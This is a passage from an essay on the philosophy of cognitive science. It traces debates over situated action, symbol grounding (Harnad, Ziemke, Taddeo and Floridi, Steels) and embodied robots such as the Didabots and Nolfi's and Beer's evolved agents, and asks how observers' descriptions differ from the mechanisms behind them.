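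It is also harder than Clancey suggests to keep the observer out of his account of his own examples. In one, AARON might describe its own activity by saying that the stick figure it is now placing in the garden is partly hidden by the object to its left. "Garden" and "hidden" are the words of someone who sees the drawing as a scene, and a program that only looks for free space on a flat surface doesn't need them.

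He did see that none of these systems was free of its designer's categories, and he ended by asking how far researchers could go in removing them. Strictly speaking, he suggested, such robots react to their sensors but never perceive, because they never form new ways of dividing up the world. (Pfeifer and Scheier later sorted the confusions that Clancey described into three separate problems.)

### Vera and Simon's defence of symbols

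In January 1993, the journal *Cognitive Science* published a special issue on "situated action". This was a loose label for the work of researchers, including Agre and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who doubted that intelligent behaviour depends mainly on stored plans and descriptions. Alonso Vera and Herbert Simon, the economist who had written about the ant, opened the issue by arguing that the supposedly new systems were familiar symbol systems.

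Vera and Simon define a symbol broadly, as a pattern that a system can compare with other patterns and that designates something. A pattern designates a thing if the system can use the pattern to gain access to the thing, so as to affect it or be affected by it. For example, the sight of a cat may create the symbol CAT in memory, which may lead to another symbol that starts the movements of stroking. The patterns may be magnetic, electrical or neural. They don't have to be words, and the system doesn't have to be conscious of them.

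By this definition, Pengi uses symbols. Agre and Chapman had said it doesn't, because "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me" isn't tied to any particular bee. Vera and Simon replied that by the same argument "that bee" and "she" would not be symbols either. Chapman had also written a related program that stacks lettered blocks and uses markers to keep track of them. Vera and Simon noted that these markers must be inside the program, since nobody had physically marked the blocks.

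Conversely, they then showed that a conventional program can do without an internal model. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. One program solves it by breaking the task into smaller ones and storing a list of goals. It never checks the pegs, so it can't recover if someone moves a disk halfway through.

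A second program looks at the pegs before each move and finds the largest disk that isn't yet on the target peg. If other disks block it, the program tries to move the largest of them out of the way, and it repeats this step if that disk is blocked too. With three disks on peg A and peg C as the target, the middle disk blocks the large one, and the small disk blocks the middle one. The program therefore moves the small disk to C, then looks again and moves the middle disk to B. It stores no list of goals, and if someone interferes, it continues from the new position. "The largest blocking disk" is as indexical and functional as anything in Pengi, and Simon described this strategy in 1979, several years before Pengi.

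This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that acting without a plan or a map means acting without representations. Vera and Simon were also right that some of their opponents confused representation with awareness. An experienced driver follows a bend without thinking about the steering wheel, but something in the driver still has to register the bend and start the arm movements. A popular example in the debate was a dieter who had to measure three quarters of half a cup of cottage cheese. The dieter filled a cup, took out half, spread the rest in a circle and removed a quarter of it, without multiplying fractions. This shows that the dieter didn't consciously do the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the dieter's brain used no representations.

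Vera and Simon had less to say about the observer. They quoted Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who had written about the set of alternatives in a model of a manager's decision, "It is not clear for what observer this space of alternatives exists". Vera and Simon answered that many symbolic programs revise their own lists of alternatives as they go. This corrects a misconception about the programs, but they revise the lists in terms that a programmer has supplied, so it is still unclear for what observer the alternatives exist.

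### Clancey's reply

Clancey (1993), in *Situated Action*, accepted that people can model almost any behaviour with symbols and that such models are useful, but he denied that the symbols must correspond to structures in the brain. He accused Vera and Simon of using "representation" for two different things. In his terms, a first-person representation is something an agent makes and interprets, such as a sentence, a sketch or a thought put into silent words. A third-person representation is a correspondence that a scientist finds by looking inside the agent.

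Vera and Simon had written that DNA represents information symbolically and that its symbols have clear denotations. Clancey replied that DNA is a code to the biologist who reads it, but the organism doesn't interpret it as meaning anything. Calling both DNA and a page of text "symbols" hides the change in point of view.

Clancey made the same point about MYCIN. When the program prints a question about whether a patient is pregnant, the user has to decide whether the word applies to a woman who has missed a period. MYCIN then matches the answer against its rules. Its advice depends on the user's judgement as much as on the matching, but the knowledge base doesn't record how the user made that judgement.

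Clancey called the internal states of Pengi "stand-ins", which correspond to things much as Morse code corresponds to letters. His distinction is too simple here. Pengi runs away when it is in the state that registers a chasing bee, so that state is more than a correspondence noted by an observer. But nothing in Pengi reads the state, so it isn't a first-person representation either. Most of the states that philosophers argue about, such as the frog's, are like this. Clancey allowed that Pengi's stand-ins combine perception and action in a way that most programs' symbols don't, but he didn't say whether this gives them content for Pengi.

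He also complained that Vera and Simon's definition covers vending machines, expert systems, cats and people, and so can't explain how people differ from the rest. This is a fair criticism of the definition as a guide to building robots, but it doesn't show that the definition is false. He proposed instead a theory, based largely on the work of the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman, in which the brain stores no descriptions and organises perception and movement afresh in every act. He offered it as a set of simplified hypotheses, and neither side presented evidence that could have tested it.

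### The rejoinder

Vera and Simon answered their critics in the same issue, which also included Suchman's (1993) *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. In their reply, they distinguished five categories of symbol to show that they hadn't confused them. They also complained that their critics' claims were "almost entirely unbuttressed by empirical evidence" and urged them to do empirical work. *Situated Cognition* (Slezak, 1994) quotes this reply and assesses the exchange.

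Slezak thinks that Vera and Simon were right about the cottage cheese example and much else, but missed Clancey's main point. More experiments wouldn't help, because both sides could accept the same results. Listing different kinds of symbol doesn't help either if one then says that they all denote things, because the question is how an internal pattern comes to denote anything. Slezak found good evidence that the confusion Clancey complained of was real. Newell had explained symbol systems by pointing out that people use books, and use the fish as a symbol for Christianity. These have derived meaning, but Newell took them as examples of what goes on in the mind. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson was even more explicit, writing that the designer invents the objects and relations that a program's sentences describe.

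Vera and Simon accept that the symbol CAT may occur when no cat is there, and say this depends on how accurately the system encodes what it senses. But suppose small dogs at dusk also regularly produce the symbol, and the system strokes them too. As with the frog and the pellet, we could call this a mistake or say that the symbol means "small furry animal", and their definition gives no way to choose between the two. The programmer who typed the letters C, A and T has a reason to call it a mistake, but the system would work just as well if the programmer had named the symbol G0047.

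## Symbol grounding: meaning for the machine or for its users, from 1990

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked what makes a program's symbol CAT stand for cats, if its name doesn't. He used "symbol" more strictly than Vera and Simon. In his sense, a symbol system consists of arbitrary tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, and explicit rules that combine them based only on their shapes. People must also be able to interpret the whole system consistently, for example by reading a chess program's tokens as pieces and moves. A thermostat isn't a symbol system because, although an observer can describe it as following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", no part of it states that rule.

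### The Chinese dictionary

Harnad accepted Searle's Chinese room argument and wrote that the meanings of a program's symbols are "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

Harnad's own illustration is a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Someone who knows no Chinese can look up a word, but will find only more Chinese words to look up. Harnad thinks learning Chinese this way is difficult but not hopeless for someone who already speaks another language, because people have deciphered ancient languages and secret codes with the help of a first language and their experience of the world. He thinks it is impossible to learn Chinese as a first language from the dictionary alone, and that a purely symbolic model of the mind faces much the same task.

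*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) restates the argument in terms of graph theory. Suppose a tiny dictionary defines "big" as "not small", "small" as "not big" and "huge" as "very big". A reader who understands "not", "very" and "small" can work out the other two words, but a reader who understands only "not" and "very" can't work out any of the three, because "big" and "small" are defined in terms of each other. Real dictionaries contain many such circles, so nobody could learn all their words from definitions. The study's long-term aim was to find the smallest set of words that a reader would have to learn in some other way before learning the rest from the dictionary.

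The standard reply from defenders of symbolic AI, such as Fodor, was that symbols get their meaning when someone connects the system to the world in the right way. Harnad agreed that a connection was necessary but thought finding the right one was nearly the same problem as explaining cognition, so engineers couldn't finish the symbolic part first and then add a camera.

### From icons to names

Harnad's remedy starts from two human abilities, which he calls discrimination and identification. With horses, for example, discrimination means telling two of them apart and judging how alike they look, and identification means recognising something as a horse rather than a mule or a donkey.

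He proposed that discrimination relies on "iconic representations", internal copies that the senses produce of the patterns objects cast on the sense organs. The system superimposes two icons and registers how much they differ. Icons aren't enough for identification, because there are too many of them and they blend into one another, with no boundary between those of horses and those of mules.

The system therefore has to reduce the icons to the features that reliably separate horses from everything it might confuse with them. Harnad called the result a "categorical representation". A few of these may be innate, but he thought that people learn most of them, and he suggested that a neural network could do the learning. The network would receive icons with feedback about their names and adjust its connections until it named them correctly.

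These names are the system's elementary symbols, and it can combine them. If "horse" and "stripes" are each connected to a detector, the system can define "zebra" as "horse & stripes". With this definition, someone who had seen horses and stripes but never a zebra could recognise one at first sight. "Zebra" gets its grounding from the other two words, and Harnad thought the rest of a language could be grounded the same way.

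In Harnad's account, an icon no more means a horse than a camera's image does, and the name "horse" by itself is only a response that the system gives to a certain class of things. The name becomes a symbol when the system can combine it with other names into statements about what belongs to which category. Harnad proposed two tests for such a system. It must meet his definition of a symbol system, and it must be able to discriminate, identify and describe all the things its symbols refer to. If it passes both, he held, its symbols have a meaning that doesn't depend on an interpreter, although this doesn't guarantee that the model has captured subjective meaning.

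### How this differs from the frame-of-reference problem

The frame-of-reference problem is how to distinguish what an observer reads into a system's states from what they mean to the system, and it can arise with a tick or a thermostat as easily as with a program. The symbol grounding problem is how a system's states could come to mean anything to the system itself. Clancey could see that the word "pregnant" in MYCIN depends on its users' judgement without knowing how to build a program that lacked this dependence. An engineer could also connect a machine's symbols to the world and still misdescribe what they stand for.

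Suppose an engineer trains a robot's vision network on a thousand photographs of animals, labelling each one "horse" or "not a horse". By chance, all the horses in the photographs are white and none of the other animals are. The network learns to answer "horse" whenever a photograph shows a white animal. The engineer tests it on a few more photographs from the same collection, sees the right word on the screen each time, and concludes that the robot recognises horses.

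The symbol now has a causal link to the world through the robot's own camera, and the link works whether or not anyone reads the screen. But the engineer is wrong about what the symbol is linked to. If the robot also defines "zebra" as "horse & stripes", it will classify a white tiger as a zebra.

Harnad's behavioural test would expose the fault as soon as someone showed the robot a brown horse and it failed to call it a horse. But the robot is wrong by the standard of the engineer who typed the labels. We could equally say that its symbol means "white animal" and that it has made no mistake. Adding a sensor doesn't remove this difficulty, which philosophers also had with the frog and the lead pellet.

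### Ziemke and the pocket calculator

The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke extended the problem from symbols to whole machines in "Rethinking Grounding", published as a conference paper in 1997 and as a book chapter in 1999. He asked how an agent's representations, behaviour and inner workings could be meaningful to the agent itself, without depending on a designer or observer.

Ziemke thought it "rather obvious" that people's thoughts and actions are intrinsic to them, while the operation and internal representations of a pocket calculator are not intrinsic to it. Crisp (2001), a student, objected in an online discussion of the paper (*Re: Ziemke: Rethinking Grounding*) that this isn't obvious, since heredity and environment shape what people do too. The calculator, at least, seems a clear case, because when it shows 12, only the user knows whether this is a number of guests or a price.

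Suppose the manufacturer adds a thermometer, and the calculator shows 12 when it is 12 degrees outside. The display is now causally linked to the weather. But the manufacturer chose that link and printed "°C" beside the display. The calculator does nothing with the reading, and the user still decides whether to take a coat.

Ziemke's main example was a neural network that Terry Regier had trained on short sequences of pictures, each showing an object and a landmark. The network learned to label the relation between the two with a word such as "on" or "into". According to the passages that Kyriacou (2001) quotes in *Ziemke: Rethinking Grounding*, Ziemke was willing to call the labels grounded, but labelling had no value for the network because it did not use the words. Even in a robot that did use them, the network's structure would still reflect Regier's ideas about how to design it. Ziemke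 compared it to an artificial heart, whose use can be intrinsic to the patient although the device itself probably never could be.

He extended the second objection even to a robot's sensors. A bee's ultraviolet vision matches the ultraviolet patterns on flowers because bees and flowers evolved together. A typical robot has infrared and ultrasonic sensors because its designers or buyers thought they would be useful. In *Ziemke on "Rethinking Grounding"*, another student's comment, Shaw (2000) replies that it is hard to see how ultrasonic sensors would hold a robot back.

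Harnad (2000), in *Re: Ziemke on "Rethinking Grounding"*, agreed with the student. He thought Ziemke had confused two kinds of dependence. A pure symbol system depends on people to interpret it, whereas any artificial system depends on people to design it, and only the first matters for grounding. For Harnad, a robot is grounded if it can do everything a person can do, in words and in action, without a human stepping in, and how it got this ability is "irrelevant". He even thought it better for people to design such a robot, since otherwise we would understand it as little as we understand ourselves.

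Harnad was right to separate design from interpretation. An engineer designed the steam controller, but the valve opens without anyone having to interpret the controller's byte. Ziemke's first objection is harder to answer, because a network can apply its labels without human help and still have no use for them. In reply, Harnad said he regarded Regier's task as a toy and thought such worries would go away for a machine with the full range of human abilities.

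This helps little with simpler machines. In a second post under the same title, Harnad (2000) allowed that the "on" and "off" of a light switch are grounded, but only trivially. We also learn little from calling them grounded, because "on" could mean that the circuit is closed, that the lamp is lit or that someone is at home, and the switch's connections to the world may fit all three.

### A ban on meaning from the designer

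In *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005), the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi set a strict condition for any solution, which they called the "zero semantical commitment condition". The machine must not start with any meanings built in, and nobody may supply them later. It may have sensors, memory and ways of learning, as long as these don't already involve meaning. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposals from the previous fifteen years and concluded that all of them failed the condition.

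Taddeo and Floridi thought Harnad's proposal failed at the stage where the network learns its categories. If a person tells the network which pictures show horses, the person has supplied the category. If the network sorts the pictures without being told, it still needs built-in biases, and someone has to check whether its groups make sense. They also asked how the system could know that having four legs, rather than being white, makes something a horse.

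Other proposals failed more obviously. Ron Sun's program CLARION learns by trial and error which actions help it reach its goals, but the programmer chooses its goals and which actions earn a reward. Sun suggested that machines could evolve their own goals. Taddeo and Floridi replied that, in simulated evolution, the programmer chooses the environment and the formula that determines which machines survive. In an experiment by Aude Billard and Kerstin Dautenhahn, eight simulated agents learned words for coloured patches and their locations by imitating a ninth, which knew the whole vocabulary from the start.

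The condition is so demanding that children fail it. They learn the word "horse" from adults who already know it, and they are born with biases about what to notice. If failing the condition meant that a learner's words had no meaning of their own, children's words would have none. It is more plausible to treat the condition as a test for explanations of where meaning first came from, because those explanations can't rely on people whose words already have meaning. On this interpretation, Harnad's robot could fail the condition and still mean something by "horse".

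Taddeo and Floridi (2007), in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem*, proposed a solution in which a robot's first symbols name its own actions. Their example is FOTOC, a robot that moves around a laboratory and contains two linked machines. The first machine controls the robot's movements, and each kind of action puts this machine into a particular internal state. The second machine receives these states in a less precise form. When it receives a new kind of state, it stores that state with an unused symbol from its stock. When it later receives a similar state, it produces the same symbol.

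In the table, X1 and X2 stand for two of these symbols.

| What FOTOC does | State of the first machine | Symbol from the second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Turns left by 15 degrees | Left | X1 |
| Turns left by 30 degrees | Left | X1 |
| Turns right | Right | X1 |
| Keeps going straight | Straight | X2 |

An observer would say that X1 means "turning". According to Taddeo and Floridi, X1's meaning for FOTOC is the internal state that goes with the action, regardless of the action's purpose. They concluded that nobody has put the meaning into the system.

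However, leaving out the purpose also removes the possibility of error. Taddeo and Floridi say the same account applies when the robot acts at random or incorrectly. If FOTOC turns left when it should have gone straight, it still produces X1, and X1 still correctly names the state the robot is in. X1 can therefore never be wrong, so it fails the usual test for representation.

Taddeo and Floridi also had to explain how such robots could come to use their symbols consistently, and they appealed to Hebb's rule, which says roughly that connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons are active together. The pairings of state and symbol that a robot uses most would then become fixed. To explain why robots would follow the rule, they imagined a simulated world in which some places give more energy to robots that do. They stressed that such a simulation has no central measure of fitness.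 But someone still has to decide where the energy goes, and they had rejected Sun's use of evolution for much the same reason.

Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, argues that the condition can't be met. If the robot has goals, it can succeed or fail, but Floridi had objected to built-in goals in other people's systems. If it has no goals, it is like a sunflower turning towards the sun, which on Floridi's own account involves no meaning. Müller doesn't think goals are enough for meaning, since plants and single-celled animals have them too. But if he is right that meaning requires goals, the condition rules out something that any solution needs.

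### Robots that agree on names

In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), the AI researcher Luc Steels wrote that almost 25 years of philosophical discussion had "shed little light on the issue". He thought that experiments with robots had settled it. In these experiments, the robots start with no shared words and develop some by playing "language games".

Taddeo and Floridi describe one of these, the guessing game, which Steels developed with Paul Vogt in the 1990s. Two robots, a speaker and a hearer, look at the same part of their surroundings. Each sorts what it sees into categories that distinguish each object from the rest. The speaker then says a name for one of its categories, and the hearer guesses which object the speaker has named. If the guess is wrong, the robots can change which names they connect with which categories. Over many rounds, they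 come to use the same names for the same objects. The 2008 chapter uses a version with colours, and Steels offers the robots' growing success in such games as the objective test of his claim.

This is an advance on Regier's network, which learned English words that Regier had picked. Nobody tells Steels's robots which name goes with which object, and they act without human help once the experiment has started. If the robots settle on the name "wabo", the experimenters have to watch them play to find out what the robots use it for, and could get it wrong.

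But success in the game doesn't show what "wabo" means to each robot. Suppose the robots face two lamps, and the taller one is also brighter. The speaker distinguishes them by height and the hearer by brightness, yet the hearer picks the right lamp every time the speaker says "wabo". An observer who records that "wabo" means the tall lamp has described the speaker's category but not the hearer's. A short, bright lamp would reveal the difference, and playing with many different lamps would make such mismatches less likely.

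Taddeo and Floridi object that the game explains how two robots come to share names for their categories, but presupposes that the categories already mean something to each robot. Similarly, adding a second person to Harnad's example wouldn't help either person learn Chinese from the dictionary. Vogt, who developed the game further, openly assumed that robots able to construct such symbols do so meaningfully.

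Müller asks for whom the robots' success counts as success. The experimenters defined what success was, and nothing else the robots do depends on whether they agree about "wabo". Ziemke made a similar complaint about Regier's labels. Steels had shown how robots can agree on a name, but not that they have any use for it.

### Easier and harder versions

Müller suspected that the two sides were trying to solve different problems. He borrowed Chalmers's distinction between the "easy" problems of consciousness, which concern abilities such as focusing attention, and the "hard" problem of why these abilities come with experience. Müller's easy problem of symbol grounding is to explain the behaviour and function of meaning and reproduce them in a machine. His hard problem is how physics gives rise to meaning, including the experience of understanding something. Steels's robots address only the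 easy problem, which Müller thinks is the only urgent one. He thinks the hard problem may not even be well formed.

This explains why Steels could announce a solution while philosophers saw no progress. But the division has no obvious place for the question of what a state means to a system. The dispute between Millikan and Neander about the frog, for example, is about more than behaviour, but it isn't obviously about experience. Müller could count it under "function" in the easy problem, but then the easy problem includes a question philosophers haven't settled. He also lists an objection by Ezequiel Di Paolo and colleagues under the easy problem. They hold that such robots lack the right kind of organisation because they have no desires and no life to lose. If they are right, Steels hasn't solved the easy problem either.

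### Systems without symbols

Pfeifer held instead that the problem disappears when a system uses no symbols, because there are then no symbols to connect to the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had already argued that robots can behave intelligently through direct links between sensing and movement, without symbolic representations.

This is correct if "symbol" is used in Harnad's strict sense. If an engineer replaces the byte in the steam controller with a wire, the controller no longer contains a symbol that needs grounding. Taddeo and Floridi reply that Brooks has only postponed the problem, because a robot will need symbols if it is ever to use language. Their point is fair, but it applies only to robots that will use language.

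The claim is much less convincing if it means that questions about content disappear too. The cells that direct a toad's strike and the map in a rat's brain aren't symbols in Harnad's sense, but people still disagree about what they represent. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) notes that several authors have extended the grounding problem to other kinds of representation. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise it for language models, which work with long lists of numbers instead of classical symbols.

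An engineer can misinterpret even a robot that has no representations. One of Ziemke's examples is a robot with two parts, one that drives it forward and one that makes it turn when it meets an obstacle. Suppose the second part responds to reflected infrared light. The robot bumps into a black box, which reflects very little, and turns away from a white curtain that it could have pushed aside. If its engineer says that it overlooked the box and mistook the curtain for an obstacle, the engineer is applying their own concept of an obstacle, because the robot turns only when the reflection is strong.

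## Robots that tested the distinction, 1995–2008

Ziemke's robot, which bumps into black boxes and turns away from curtains, is so simple that anyone can check an engineer's description of it against its wiring. In the 1990s researchers built or evolved several such robots, partly to find out how far an observer's description can differ from the mechanism. Some came from Rolf Pfeifer's laboratory in Zurich, where Pfeifer and Christian Scheier also divided the frame-of-reference problem, which Clancey had named, into three parts.

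### Three parts of the problem

Pfeifer and Scheier divide the frame-of-reference problem into three issues. The perspective issue is that an observer's view of an agent differs from the agent's own, so a description of its behaviour need not describe anything inside it. The behaviour-versus-mechanism issue is that behaviour comes from an agent and its surroundings together, so the mechanism alone can't explain it. The complexity issue is that complicated behaviour doesn't imply a complicated mechanism, as with Simon's ant.

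*Embodied Cognitive Science*, a chapter of a 1999 textbook, illustrates the perspective issue with a friend who gets up in a cafeteria and leaves for a class. One onlooker might divide this into "avoiding a chair" and "going toward the exit", and another into "moving left leg forward" and "moving right leg forward". The onlookers choose these divisions, so neither can conclude that the friend's brain has a separate module for each item. Likewise, in the chapter's account, animals don't have tasks, and "collecting food" is an observer's summary of what their behaviour achieves.

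The engineer Tad McGeer designed a two-legged machine that walks down a gentle slope with no motors and no controller, an extreme case of the behaviour-versus-mechanism issue. The roboticist Stefano Nolfi explains in *Behavior and Cognition as a Complex Adaptive System* that gravity and the impact of the feet move the body, and that each movement changes the forces that produce the next one. McGeer chose the length and mass of the legs and the size of the feet to keep this cycle going. The machine has no internal states that could represent walking, but Pfeifer and Scheier remark that someone who only watched such a machine might suppose it had an internal representation of walking.

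They also admit that people still dispute "where the description ends and the mechanism begins". Building a robot settles only part of this dispute, because the builder knows the mechanism but still has to choose words for it. Calling a part an "obstacle sensor" already describes it from the builder's point of view.

### Robots that tidy up by avoiding things

The Didabots (short for "didactic robots"), also known as Swiss robots, are small wheeled robots that Maris and te Boekhorst described in 1996. Each has two infrared sensors, which respond to light reflected from nearby objects. A simple neural network connects the sensors to the motors so that stimulation on the left makes the robot turn right, and vice versa. The designers intended this as a rule for avoiding obstacles.

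The researchers put the robots in an arena with foam cubes scattered at random. After about 20 minutes, the cubes stood in a few clusters or along the wall. A visitor would probably say that the robots had tidied up, but the robots' network contained nothing about cubes, pushing or clusters.

The explanation is that the robot's two sensors each cover only a limited angle, and neither covers the space straight ahead. A robot that meets a cube head-on gets no signal from it and drives on, pushing the cube, which is light enough to slide. When another cube comes within range of a sensor at its side, the robot turns away, leaving the first cube near the second.

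Two cubes together make a robot more likely to leave a third beside them, so clusters tend to grow. The robots have no memory and don't learn, so they follow the same rule throughout the 20 minutes, but the rule's effects change as the arena changes.

The robot pushes a cube because it can't detect it, and leaves it near the others because it is avoiding them. The visitor's description, in which the robot finds a cube and takes it to the others, therefore gets the mechanism almost backwards. In *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, Pfeifer and Bongard list as a common prejudice the belief that a robot needs some way of recognising the objects it is supposed to collect.

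If someone moves the sensors to the front, the robots avoid the cubes most of the time and no longer form clusters, even though the network is unchanged. Someone with only a diagram of the network could not tell whether it belonged to a robot that gathers cubes or one that avoids them.

Pfeifer and Scheier also say that the robots have no internal representation of cubes. Whether this is right depends on what counts as a representation. The paper mostly concerns what the philosopher Robert Cummins called covariance, by which a structure in a frog's brain represents motion if its activity varies with motion in front of the frog. By that standard, the signal from a Didabot's left sensor represents something, since it varies with whether there is a cube or a wall on the left. The robot also uses the signal, and we could call the signal wrong if a black cube reflected too little light to trigger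 the sensor. A follower of Ramsey would say that the signal is only a relay. The experiment gives good reason to deny that the robot's internal states mean "cube" or "cluster", but it doesn't rule out that they mean "something on the left".

### The spacing of a fly's eye

The signals of both the Didabots and the housefly are hard to interpret without knowing where the sensors are. As a fly moves forward, things beside it cross its field of view faster than things ahead. For objects at the same distance, the speed is proportional to the sine of the angle between the object and the direction of flight, so it is very low near the front, half its maximum at 30 degrees and greatest at 90 degrees.

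The fly's eye has many small facets that point in slightly different directions, with an array of identical motion detectors behind them. These directions are closer together at the front than at the side. Suppose an object 30 degrees from the direction of flight crosses the field of view at 50 degrees per second. An equally distant object at 90 degrees would cross at 100 degrees per second. If neighbouring facets are 1 degree apart in the first direction and 2 degrees apart in the second, each object takes a fiftieth of a second to pass from one facet to the next, so the two detectors give the same signal.

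A scientist who recorded equal signals from two identical detectors might well conclude that the two objects were crossing the field of view at the same speed, when one was moving twice as fast as the other. Tracing the neurons behind the eye wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the fly has no circuit that corrects for the difference in speed. The spacing of the facets makes one unnecessary. Pfeifer and Scheier, who take the example from work by Franceschini and colleagues, conclude that to an outside observer the detectors represent motion governed by a sine law, not linear motion.

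The signal could equally be about distance. If the fly is moving at a constant speed, the time an object takes to pass from one facet to the next depends only on how far away it is. This reading would suit a fly that uses its detectors to avoid obstacles. Knowing the shape of the eye rules out some readings, but it doesn't settle whether the signal is about speed or distance, much as knowing how the frog's eye works didn't settle whether its signal was about flies or small dark things.

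### Walls and cylinders

Psychologists' models of how people learn categories mostly left out the body. In ALCOVE, a neural network from 1992, each input unit codes a feature the modeller has chosen, and each output unit stands for a category. The modeller interprets the output units' activity as the probability of choosing each category. The modeller, rather than the network, therefore supplies the labels for both the inputs and the outputs.

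In 1996 Nolfi tried a similar task with readings from a real robot. He used a Khepera, a round robot about 5 centimetres across whose infrared sensors have a range of about 5 centimetres. Pfeifer and Scheier report that he placed it in front of walls and small cylinders and recorded readings from six sensors at 180 orientations and 20 distances, or 3,600 positions for each kind of object. He then trained networks on these static readings to output 0 for a wall and 1 for a cylinder.

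Networks whose inputs were connected directly to the output classified 22 percent of the patterns correctly. Networks with a layer of four hidden units between them averaged 35 percent, and adding four more units did not help.

These figures are puzzling, because a network that always answered "wall" would get about half of the patterns right. "Correct" must have meant something stricter, but Pfeifer and Scheier don't define it. Their maps of the results have one mark for each position of the robot, rather than separate marks for the wall and the cylinder. This would fit a rule that counted a position as correct only if the network identified both objects from there. Under such a rule, a network that always gave the same answer would score zero, and random guessing would score about 25 percent.

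The maps, which are more informative than the percentages, show that the networks succeeded only when the object was within 32 millimetres and no more than 120 degrees to the left or right. Beyond those limits the sensors detected little or nothing, so walls and cylinders produced much the same readings, and no training could have taught the networks to tell them apart. More surprisingly, the networks also failed at some positions very close to the object. The experiment is therefore better evidence that single readings are often ambiguous than that the networks learned poorly.

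Nolfi then let the networks move the robot by controlling its wheels. He began with 100 networks whose connections had random strengths. He scored each one over five trials of 500 actions by how long it kept the robot within 8 centimetres of the cylinder. He copied the 20 best networks five times each, with random changes, and repeated the process for 100 generations. He ran the evolution in simulation, using the recorded sensor readings, and then tested the evolved networks in the real robot.

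The evolved robots avoided walls and stayed near the cylinder. Networks without hidden units did better on average than those with them. Pfeifer and Scheier see this as a sign that movement can replace internal processing. They also report Nolfi's simpler explanation, that larger networks have more connections, so evolution has more possibilities to search.

The robots kept moving beside the cylinder, back and forth and slightly from side to side. In *Evolving Emergent Behaviours*, Nolfi describes their behaviour with four rules: go forward when the sensors are inactive, turn left when the right sensors are active, turn right when the left ones are, and go backward when the front ones are. Beside a wall, a left turn leads to a reading that produces another left turn, until the robot has turned away. Beside a cylinder, a left turn leads to a reading that produces a right turn, which leads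 to another left turn, so the same rules keep the robot there. The rules work only if the robot turns by suitable amounts, and Nolfi adds that even someone with a complete description of the robot and the arena could hardly predict the result without watching it.

Pfeifer and Scheier present these robots as having solved a categorisation task, but Nolfi says the robots do not discriminate between walls and cylinders at all. In his account, an observer thinks the robot must explore, identify the kind of object it has met, and then approach or avoid it, but the robot never identifies the object.

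*Behavior Emergence in Autonomous Robot Control* (Slušný, Vidnerová and Neruda, 2007) reports a similar experiment. A robot could score at most 2,500 points, and would score 1,250 by staying beside a wall throughout. The best type of network averaged 2,331. According to the paper, a successful robot "is able to discriminate between wall and cylinder".

Both descriptions fit the behaviour. The robots discriminate in the sense that they reliably stay near cylinders and leave walls, but the simplest of Nolfi's robots have no internal state that registers which kind of object is there. Each of their sensor readings leads directly to a movement, and they keep no record of earlier readings. Walls and cylinders produce different sequences of movement over many steps, but only an observer can compare the sequences.

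### Catching circles and avoiding diamonds

Randall Beer's simulated agents, also from 1996, did more internal processing. Beer wanted to study what he called minimally cognitive behaviour, which his later paper *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception* defines as "the simplest behavior that raises issues of genuine cognitive interest". He justified studying such simple agents there by arguing that debates about how cognition works had often relied more on competing intuitions than on facts.

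Each agent could move left and right while a circle or a diamond fell towards it. It had to catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Seven sensors measured the distance to the object along different lines. They fed five neurons, which were all connected to one another and to two motor neurons. Beer evolved the connections, as Nolfi had. He found it much harder to evolve agents that could tell the shapes apart than agents that only had to line up with an object.

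One successful agent spent the first 20 time units centring itself under the object and the next 20 scanning it. It then stayed under a circle or moved away from a diamond. Pfeifer and Scheier report that it could classify all the objects correctly. Beer thought that the agent was doing more than centring an object and matching a static pattern, because the scanning seemed essential. An observer might instead suppose that it compared each object with a stored picture, since centring would put every object in a standard position.

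This explains how the agent's movements made the task easier, but not what happened in its neurons. The five neurons were connected to one another, so they could carry traces of earlier readings, which the simplest of Nolfi's networks could not. The agent's path alone doesn't show whether the neurons entered one state for circles and another for diamonds.

### Learning size by circling

Pfeifer and Scheier designed their own robot to use movement in this way. It was a Khepera with a gripper, in an arena with 15 small cylinders and 15 large ones. The robot had to bring the small cylinders, which were 1.5 centimetres across, to a home base. It had to learn to ignore the large ones, which were 4 centimetres across and too heavy for it to lift. Its eight sensors each had about 1,000 possible readings, giving roughly 10<sup>24</sup> combinations. As the robot approached an object, its readings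 for the two sizes overlapped.

The robot's program ran three processes continuously. One drove the robot forward, one turned it away from obstacles, and one turned it slightly towards anything at its side. Together they made it circle any cylinder it came alongside, although none of them was specifically for circling.

While the robot circled a cylinder, its sensor readings hardly changed, but its wheels turned at different speeds. Suppose the robot keeps the cylinder on its left while its right wheel turns at speed 10. Its left wheel might turn at speed 4 around a small cylinder and at speed 8 around a large one. The difference between the wheels is 6 for the small cylinder and 2 for the large one, because the robot has to turn more sharply around a smaller object.

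At first the robot tried to pick up every cylinder it met. Whenever it succeeded, the learning process reinforced the sequence of readings and movements that led to the success. Eventually it stopped trying to pick up the large ones. Pfeifer and Scheier say, based purely on this change in behaviour, that it had acquired "category knowledge". By their own account of the perspective issue, this is an observer's description, and they accept that it leaves open how the robot represents the knowledge.

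It also leaves open what the category is. In this arena, every small cylinder was also light enough to lift. Suppose someone adds a small cylinder filled with lead, and the robot circles it, tries to pick it up and fails. If the category is "small", the robot classed the cylinder correctly, but if it is "liftable", the robot made a mistake. The robot could at least register the failure, because its gripper had a sensor that detected whether it was holding anything. A frog that swallows a lead pellet may get no such signal.

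### Who takes the difference?

To explain why movement helps, Pfeifer and Scheier use a distinction that Andy Clark and Chris Thornton introduced in 1997. In a type-1 problem, the regularity that connects inputs with outputs is apparent in the inputs, while in a type-2 problem it appears only after the inputs are transformed. Clark and Thornton illustrate this with six cases, each with two inputs and one output. The last column gives the difference between the inputs, ignoring the sign.

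| First input | Second input | Output | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
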